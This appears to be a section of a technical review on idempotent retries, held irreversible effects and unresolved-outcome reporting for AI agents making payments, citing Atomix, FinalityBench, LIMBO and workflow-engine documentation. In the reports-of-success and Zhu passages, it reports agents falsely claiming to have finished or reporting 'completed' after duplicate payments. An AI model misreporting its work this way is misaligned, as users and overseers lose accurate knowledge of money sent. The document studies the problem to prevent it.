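Postponing an irreversible step is safer than offsetting it afterwards. The simplest way to do this is to have the agent prepare a draft. If a request to create a draft email times out and the agent repeats it, the worst result is two drafts, and someone can delete one before sending the other. The final "send" still needs protection, but it is a single short step.

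Try-confirm-cancel extends the idea of a card authorization to other services. The first request only reserves something, and a second request either confirms the reservation or cancels it. An unconfirmed reservation expires. The corrected retry would then go like this:

1. Attempt 1 asks the provider to reserve $480 and times out.
2. Attempt 2 asks it to reserve $408 and gets back reservation R2.
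3. The agent confirms R2, and the $408 moves.
4. At 90 s attempt 1 finally runs and creates reservation R1 for $480. Nobody confirms R1, so it expires.

The confirmation can time out too, but the agent can safely repeat it because it names R2, which the provider can carry out only once. The harness must ignore the late reply about R1, since confirming R1 as well would pay the supplier twice. The main disadvantage is that R1 ties up $480 until it expires. If the account holds $500 and R1 arrives first, the provider will refuse to reserve the $408.

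A gateway can also hold each irreversible request briefly before forwarding it, as email programs do when they offer to undo a sent message. With a 60-second hold, the $480 request would still be at the gateway when the user corrects the amount at 30 seconds, and the gateway could replace it. The gateway should immediately notify the agent of the hold, or the agent may time out and send another request.

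Not every payment needs a long hold. Mondaq's alert recommends pausing for confirmation when the merchant or amount is unusual or the payment method is new.

### Holding effects until the whole job is ready

Instead of waiting for a fixed time, a gateway can hold an effect until the rest of the job has succeeded. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a system that does this for agents' tool calls. Each tool has an adapter, a small piece of code that lists the records a call touches and how reversible its effect is:

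| Kind of effect | Example | When it happens | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A hotel booking | Immediately | Atomix cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
| Bufferable | A change to a local file | When the job commits | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | A confirmation email | When the job commits | Atomix discards the unsent email |

For an irreversible call, the agent immediately gets a reply that the action is in a queue. Atomix releases the action only after two things have happened. The software that coordinates the agents must first close the job, so that nobody can add further steps. Earlier jobs that touch the same records must also have finished. Each job T has a number e(T), and each record r has a counter called frontier(r). T can commit only if

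frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every record r that T has read or may change.

The coordinating software raises frontier(r) to a number only after every job on r with a lower number has ended. If jobs 33 and 34 both concern invoice 1042, job 34 waits for job 33 to end. A fencing token instead lets job 34 proceed and blocks job 33. Waiting keeps the jobs in order, but a stuck job can delay the ones behind it until the coordinating software gives up on it.

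Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with a real mail and webhook receiver. They interrupted a job in five ways, including tool failures, timeouts and out-of-date reads, with 100 trials of each. In every trial the correct result was to send no message:

| Method | Messages sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |
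| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |

In a separate check, the methods delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out. Sagas did badly because they act first and compensate later, and compensation cannot recall an email. Atomix did no better than try-confirm-cancel or the locks. Its advantage is that an adapter takes about 17 lines of code, compared with 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the locks.

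The perfect score also depends on a correct label, as the 300 mistaken messages show. It excludes effects that the provider commits before the adapter has recorded the call; Mohammadi and colleagues logged those effects separately.

Another test used customer-service tasks for an online shop, with a 30% chance of a fault on each tool call. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay completed 16, while six other methods completed at most 7%. The large gap between Atomix and checkpoint replay in the email test therefore comes from holding the irreversible step, not from better recovery in general.

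Holding an effect helps only until it is released. If Atomix releases the $480 payment and the reply is lost, the agent again has an ordinary timeout. A job with two irreversible effects can also stop after the first. Mohammadi and colleagues note that software running above the tools cannot prevent this unless the tools support a shared commit, so Atomix stops and records which effects it released.

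### Payments that have no outcome yet

Sometimes a payment has neither succeeded nor failed, so the agent can't learn the outcome even from a perfect status check. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) studies this with 321 simulated online orders. A merchant has sent a card capture, and the agent must decide whether to ship the goods, charge again, refund or wait. Shipping and refunding can't be undone.

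The agent can read records from the payment processor and from the merchant's ledger, business software and bank. Messages to these systems may arrive late, twice or not at all. A separate tool, the authoritative probe, reads the simulator's true history. It returns "unknown" until the payment has an outcome.

In one case, the merchant sends a capture at 10 s, which settles at 300 s, but the message to the processor's records gets lost. The agent takes over at 120 s and must ship by 600 s. If it relies on those records, it may conclude that the payment failed, and charging again with a new idempotency key would make the customer pay twice. If it waits and uses the probe after 300 s, it learns that the payment settled and can ship on time.

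Sharma also built 45 pairs of orders that look identical when the agent takes over, both in the four systems and to the probe. In each pair, one payment later settles and the other fails. The table compares three simple programs with a reference that knows in advance how and when each payment will end:

| Program | Orders handled exactly right | Average loss, all orders | Average loss, matched pairs |
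|---|---|---|---|
| Ships at the first sign of payment | 65.7% | $163.61 | $253.53 |
| Reads the ordinary records and then acts | 54.0% | $128.19 | $116.97 |
| Waits for the probe before any irreversible action | 85.4% | $31.37 | $103.91 |

Shipping early makes many correct decisions because most payments settle, but its mistakes are expensive, and on the matched pairs it did worst of the nine programs tested. The cautious program lost most of its money on orders whose outcome came after the shipping deadline, at $245.16 per order. More checking wouldn't have helped with those orders because there was no outcome to find before the deadline.

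Language models were also cautious. On a smaller set of 86 runs, Gemini 3.6 Flash made the right decision in 93.0%, the same share as the cautious program, but it lost $13.99 per order compared with the program's $6.30. The three models that Sharma could evaluate took an irreversible action before the outcome existed in only 0.4% of runs, but Li's agents resent most late requests after checking once. The difference may arise because Sharma's prompt explained that a submitted capture has no outcome at first, and because an answer of "unknown" is harder to misread than an empty list.

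All three models come from one company, and every order is simulated. (The limitations section also says that no model took part, but that passage is apparently left over from an earlier version.) A more serious limit is that the probe is always available. Sharma acknowledges that the benchmark shows how valuable such a probe is, but not how well an agent would reason without one.

### What the agent needs to know about a provider

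Zhu and colleagues list what recovery software must know before it can choose between waiting, retrying and compensating:

| Capability | Question for the provider |
|---|---|
| Deduplication | Does it recognise a repeated key, and for how long? |
| Query | Does a status check cover this attempt or only the current state, and how far behind can it be? |
| Commit bound | How long after acceptance can a request still take effect? |
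| Final response | Does a reply mean that the attempt is settled or only that the provider has received it? |
| Compensation | Is there a reverse action, and is it safe to repeat? |
| Authorization | Does the provider check permission at acceptance or at commit? |
| Resources | What do calls and waiting cost, and when is the deadline? |

If the provider lacks one of these capabilities, better records on the agent's side don't replace it.

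Zhu and colleagues then tested whether advice based on this information helps a model recover. Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each worked through 29 simulated scenarios twice with the same evidence, but one of the two times a planning program also recommended the next step. A safety check blocked a proposed action if it could cause new harm in any situation consistent with the evidence.

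A run counted as certified only if the evidence proved that the task was complete and that no request still in progress could spoil it. With advice, 30 of 58 runs were certified, compared with 9 of 58 without it. No situation went better without the advice. With advice, the safety check also blocked fewer unsafe proposals (123 versus 317), and the models falsely claimed to have finished less often (76 times versus 218).

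However, the planner knew every possible outcome of the current attempt and of any later one, which no real provider could tell it. It may also have been more elaborate than necessary. In a separate comparison without language models, a few fixed rules completed 28 of 37 situations, as many as the planner did. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether a model would benefit as much from advice based on those rules.

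### Reporting a payment as unresolved

In that comparison, the planner and the rules each reached the goal in 30 situations but could certify only 28. In one of the other two, the action had taken place, but the provider offered no status check and the evidence still allowed for a lost or pending request. "Unresolved" was the correct report even though the work was done. (In the second, the action took effect after its permission had expired.)

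An agent shouldn't report a payment as unresolved while it can still retry safely. In the plain retry, it can resend the $480 payment with the original idempotency key while the key is valid. In the corrected retry, it has no safe way to send the $408 payment if the provider offers no reliable cancellation, no fencing and no enforced time limit. It should then report the payment as unresolved.

"Payment failed" would be wrong, because it invites the user or another agent to pay again. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handover list the requests sent, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the work still to do, the permitted next steps and the resources used. For the invoice, a report at 40 s could contain the following:

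| Item | Invoice 1042 |
|---|---|
| Requests sent | One payment of $480, attempt A1, key K1, sent at 0 s. One cancellation, sent at 31 s |
| Known effects | None. The payment list was empty at 40 s, and the provider has only acknowledged the cancellation |
| Still possible | The $480 never goes out, or it goes out later |
| Still to do | The supplier should receive $408 in total |
| Permitted next steps | Check A1 again, repeat the cancellation, or ask the provider's support staff |
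| Not permitted yet | Sending the $408, or requesting a refund |
| Used so far | 40 seconds, one payment request, one cancellation and one status check |

The report also needs a time for the next check and the name of the person responsible, so the supplier doesn't stay unpaid because everyone is waiting.

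## Where to enforce the rule: model, harness or provider

The rule that an invoice gets only one payment can be enforced in any of three places. The model can check before it pays again, the harness can attach keys or hold back a repeated request, and the provider can refuse the second request. Li compared the three on LIMBO, his benchmark of simulated services and injected faults, keeping the tasks and faults the same.

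### What the model can settle, and what only the provider can

After a lost reply, a misleading server error or a half-finished batch, looking at the provider's records right away usually shows what happened. After a late commit it doesn't, because the effect isn't there yet. If the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets no error and has no reason to look. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate:

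| Model | Lost reply, misleading error or partial batch | Late commit | Delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| gpt-6-sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| claude-opus-5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| grok-4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| mai-code-1.1-flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |

A better model makes a large difference in the first column but almost none in the last. The errors in the first column are often simple. In one run, gpt-5.4-mini got a server error after sending an email and immediately sent it again, although the first copy had gone out.

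Li also put numbers on this. He fitted a statistical model that predicts whether an episode will contain a duplicate from three facts: which AI model ran, which fault occurred, and what the tool's contract was. The contract means whether a write accepts a key or is safe to repeat, and how well the agent can read it back. The "explained variance" is how much these facts improve the prediction. To divide the credit, Li's method adds the facts in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

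| Share of the explained variance | A read-back can settle the fault | A read-back can't |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool's contract | 30% | 81% |
| Kind of fault | 18% | 10% |

The 53% means that, for faults in the first group, about half of the improvement in the prediction came from knowing which model ran, not that models caused 53% of the duplicates. The shares also depend on which models were tested. In a second experiment with only strong models, the model's share in the first group fell to 39% because those models behave alike. The 8% combines late commits, where the models range from 25% to 72%, with double delivery, where they hardly differ.

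Li registered his analysis plan before the main experiment and added this split afterwards. The planned analysis combined all the faults and attributed 56% to the kind of fault, 36% to the contract and 9% to the model. An analysis chosen after seeing the data deserves some suspicion, but the first table shows the same pattern without any statistics. The duplication rates also show the contract's effect. The six strongest models duplicated only 1.5% of writes that accepted an idempotency key and none of those that were naturally safe to repeat.

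### Three harnesses and one hidden retry

Li ran gpt-5.6-sol in a minimal loop of his own and in three production harnesses, and measured how often it duplicated an action:

| Harness | Few writes accept keys | Few writes accept keys, with guard | All writes accept keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal loop | 35% | 34% | 0% |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 37% | 36% | 0% |
| Hermes | 35% | 31% | 0% |
| Codex CLI | 36% | 37% | 0% |

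The harnesses differed far more in the number of tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) they used. An episode used about 153,000 in Codex CLI and 12,000 in the minimal loop. Li gave every harness the same opening instructions and, where he could, only the sandbox's tools, so the comparison leaves out some differences that users would see.

A harness can still do a lot of harm if it retries on its own. Li tested a layer that resends a request up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a rate limit, as many software kits do by default. He compared it with two other changes on four models. The figures are the share of faulted episodes in which the agent finished the task and nothing happened twice:

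| Model | No change | Reliability advice in the prompt | Automatic retries | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 79% | 78% | 51% | 76% |
| claude-opus-5.5 | 77% | 77% | 51% | 77% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 74% | 77% | 51% | 76% |
| mai-code-1.1-flash | 59% | 67% | 48% | 76% |

Automatic retries cut the average from 72% to 50%. They also eliminated the strong models' advantage, because the layer sent the second request before the model could check anything. A layer that resent only after a rate limit or a "temporarily unavailable" error did no harm, because in LIMBO both errors mean that the service hasn't carried out the request.

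The guard is a software wrapper around the tools, in under 200 lines of code. It attaches idempotency keys where the tool accepts them, checks before an identical retry, checks again after any documented read lag, and blocks a repeat that it can't check. It also reports unknown outcomes to the model. This raised the score of the weakest of the four models from 59% to 76%.

For gpt-6-sol, the guard raised the share of late-commit episodes with duplicates from 50% to 71%. The share in which the model asked the operator fell from 12% to 3%, while the share in which it checked and then retried rose from 59% to 88%. Li attributes this to the guard's message that it would verify before any identical retry, a check that is of little use while the first request is still in a queue. That explanation is plausible, but he tested removing the message only on the two models that the guard helped most.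 He advises attaching keys silently, or stating the uncertainty without promising to resolve it.

Even the test program that could see every request in transit raised the average only to 87%. The average reached 99% when every write accepted a key and the guard attached the keys. Li added both tests after registering his plan, but this matters less for the comparison with keys than for the variance shares, because that comparison is a controlled experiment on identical tasks.

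All of this evidence comes from one study by a single author, Li, who ran twelve task templates on simulated services and reached every model through one gateway at its default settings. Nobody has yet repeated the study on real providers. Li works at Microsoft, which makes one of the harnesses and one of the models, but the results aren't favorable to either.

### Reports of success

LIMBO ends each task with a form in which the agent gives a status and lists any operations it is unsure about. The agents reported "completed" in 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate, and in 80% they also left the list empty.

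Such a report misleads the user even when it is reasonable given what the agent has received, so a harness shouldn't close an operation on the agent's word alone. Jarmak proposes a suitable rule, in which a worker's claim to be done makes its result ready for checking and only evidence from outside the worker completes the job. For the invoice, the harness should read the payment list after the report and again once the provider's longest delay has passed.

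### What a workflow engine guarantees

People often suggest workflow engines such as Temporal for making agents reliable. Temporal divides a job into a workflow, which sets the order of the steps, and activities, which each do one piece of work, such as calling a payment provider. It records the result of each completed activity so that the job can resume after a crash.

According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, an activity that may retry is "observed as completed exactly once", but it may run several times. If an activity pays the $480 and its worker crashes before reporting back, Temporal has no record of a result, so it runs the activity again. Temporal's promise is narrower than the one in Google's *Durable AI agent with Gemini and Temporal*, that "no tool calls are incorrectly repeated".

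Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* explains that the code keeps running after an attempt exceeds its time limit, so it can overlap with the next attempt that Temporal schedules. Several Temporal SDKs cancel the old code about five seconds after the timeout, but that can't withdraw a request already in a provider's queue. Temporal discards any result the old attempt reports after the timeout. This protects Temporal's records from the old attempt, much as a fencing token would, but the provider can still make the payment.

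By default, Temporal retries a failed activity indefinitely, first after one second and then after waits that double up to 100 seconds. Suppose the activity has a timeout of 30 seconds, the provider always takes 90 seconds, and the request has no idempotency key. Temporal would start ten attempts in the first ten minutes, each of which would pay the supplier. Temporal advises setting the timeout above the longest time an activity can take, which requires knowing that time.

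Temporal's *Fixed Count of Retries* shows a program that attempts a payment three times, with a 10-second timeout for each attempt. If all three time out, the program logs "Payment failed", and the suggested next steps are to alert someone, compensate or escalate. But the payment may have gone through or may still be pending, so the program should log "outcome unknown" instead.

Temporal leaves duplicate detection to the service that the activity calls. It suggests making the key from the workflow run's ID and the activity's ID, which stay the same when Temporal retries. But a second tool call by the model gets a new tool-call ID and normally starts a new activity with a new ID, so the service wouldn't recognize it as a retry. According to Temporal's *Activity Execution*, a run can also reuse an activity's ID once that activity has closed. If a developer sets the IDs by hand and reuses one,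 a second invoice could get the first one's confirmation. Storing the key under the operation identifier avoids both problems.

AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes two modes that developers can choose between in Amazon's engine. The default mode runs an interrupted step again. The second mode saves a start marker before running the step and raises an error if the step is interrupted. It still permits ordinary retries, so the developer must also turn those off to ensure that the step runs at most once. Even then, a crash between the start marker and the request leaves the invoice unpaid, so a warning in the documentation is wrong to say that this combination makes the step run exactly once.

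AWS also advises treating a duplicate-request error as a success, since it usually means the first attempt worked. With Stripe, for example, the same kind of error can mean the first attempt is still running, so the harness has to read the error's details before it reports a payment.

An engine is therefore a good place to keep the operation, its key and its history, but it can't supply a check that the provider lacks. Jarmak's rule of thumb, based on experience, is to use an engine if a crash could lose valuable work, if the job waits for outside events, or if the job has irreversible effects. A payment agent meets at least the last condition.

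### A retry procedure in eight steps

The harness should run the procedure that combines these mechanisms, because that procedure has to survive both a crash and a change in the model's plan. It assumes a provider that honours idempotency keys, checks fencing tokens at the commit and offers an up-to-date list of payments.

1. Record the operation. Save "pay the supplier once for invoice 1042" under an operation identifier, in a place that restoring a checkpoint doesn't overwrite. If a record already exists, continue from it.
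2. Fix the key. Generate K1 and save it with the complete request.
3. Take an epoch. Get the next fencing token for this invoice, 33, and save that too.
4. Dispatch. Write attempt A1 into the record, then send it. Allow the software kit to retry only if it resends the same request with the same key and token.
5. Classify the failure. If the reply shows that the provider hasn't acted, fix the cause or wait, then send again. If the outcome is unclear but the request is unchanged and K1 is still valid, resend the saved request with K1 and token 33 until a final answer arrives. Go on to step 6 if the request has changed, the key has expired, another worker has taken over, or the provider keeps returning a saved server error.
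6. Close the old epoch. Register token 34 with the provider and wait for the confirmation.
7. Read every payment for this invoice, whatever the amount.
8. Retry, compensate or escalate. If there is no payment, send the current request with token 34 and a new key, K2, and treat any failure as in step 5. If the right amount has gone out, report the invoice as paid. If the wrong amount has gone out, correct the difference as a separate operation with its own record and key. If step 6 or 7 gave no reliable answer, send nothing and hand the case to a person.

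The new key in step 8 is necessary even when the amount hasn't changed, because the provider may have saved its refusal of attempt 1 under K1. Using K2 is safe because attempt 1 can no longer commit.

Here are both versions of the invoice example, with a provider that claims K1 as soon as it accepts attempt 1:

| Time | Plain retry | Corrected retry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Steps 1–4: the harness sends $480 with K1 and token 33 | The same |
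| 30 s | Step 5: the request is unchanged, so the harness resends it with K1 and token 33 | Step 5: the amount is now $408, so the harness saves the new request and goes on |
| 31 s | The provider replies that the first request is still running | Steps 6 and 7: the harness registers token 34 and finds no payment |
| 32 s | The harness waits | Step 8: the provider pays $408 under K2 and token 34 |
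| 90 s | Attempt 1 pays $480 | The provider refuses attempt 1 because of token 33 |
| 95 s | The harness asks again with K1 and gets the confirmation | Nothing more to do |
| Supplier receives | $480 | $408 |

The plain retry never reaches step 6, because closing the epoch would block a payment that the user still wants.

Software can compare two requests, but it can't always determine whether "pay them $408" corrects an earlier request to pay invoice 1042 or refers to a different bill, so that decision remains with the model and the user. The payment tool should therefore require an invoice number, and the harness should ask the user if the number is missing.

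### When the provider offers less

Few providers offer everything that the procedure assumes. With only one mechanism, or none, the harness can do the following after an unclear failure:

| Provider offers | Plain retry | Corrected retry |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | Resend the $480 with K1 while the key is valid | Don't send the $408 with a new key. Sending it with K1 rules out two payments, but the $480 may be the one that goes through |
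| Fencing only | Register token 34, then have a person find out whether the $480 had already gone out. If not, send it with token 34 | The same, but send the $408 |
| A status query only | Send again only if the answer is that attempt 1 has ended without paying, or if an enforced time limit has passed and the list is empty | The same, but send the $408 |
| Nothing | Send nothing more and report the payment as unresolved | The same |

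If idempotency keys are the only safeguard, the harness should send the $408 request under K1 only if the provider compares request contents. If the provider returns a mismatch error, the harness can resend the original $480 request with K1 to learn its outcome, and recover the $72 difference if the $480 was paid. This doesn't work once K1 has expired.

Fencing stops attempt 1 if it hasn't committed, but doesn't show whether it already has. A person can find out from the bank statement, which is conclusive once every earlier payment has had time to appear. Requests with equal tokens both pass, so each further attempt needs a new token and a new check for earlier payments, and the SDK's own retries have to be turned off. For the same reason, fencing doesn't help if the network delivers one request twice.

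The last row applies when a provider offers only a status query, documents no time limit and never returns a final answer.

For a provider in the last row, the team's useful choices are the ones it makes before the first request. It can have the agent prepare the payment and a person send it, choose another provider, or decide that a duplicate is acceptable. For example, an alert to an on-call engineer is probably worth sending twice if otherwise nobody would get it.

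The harness must determine which row applies before it sends anything, and developers currently usually have to look this up in each provider's documentation. The Model Context Protocol lets a server mark a tool as safe to repeat, but only as a hint. Li proposes adding a standard argument for the idempotency key, a status operation for every write, and documented limits on how late a request can commit and how long its effect can take to appear.
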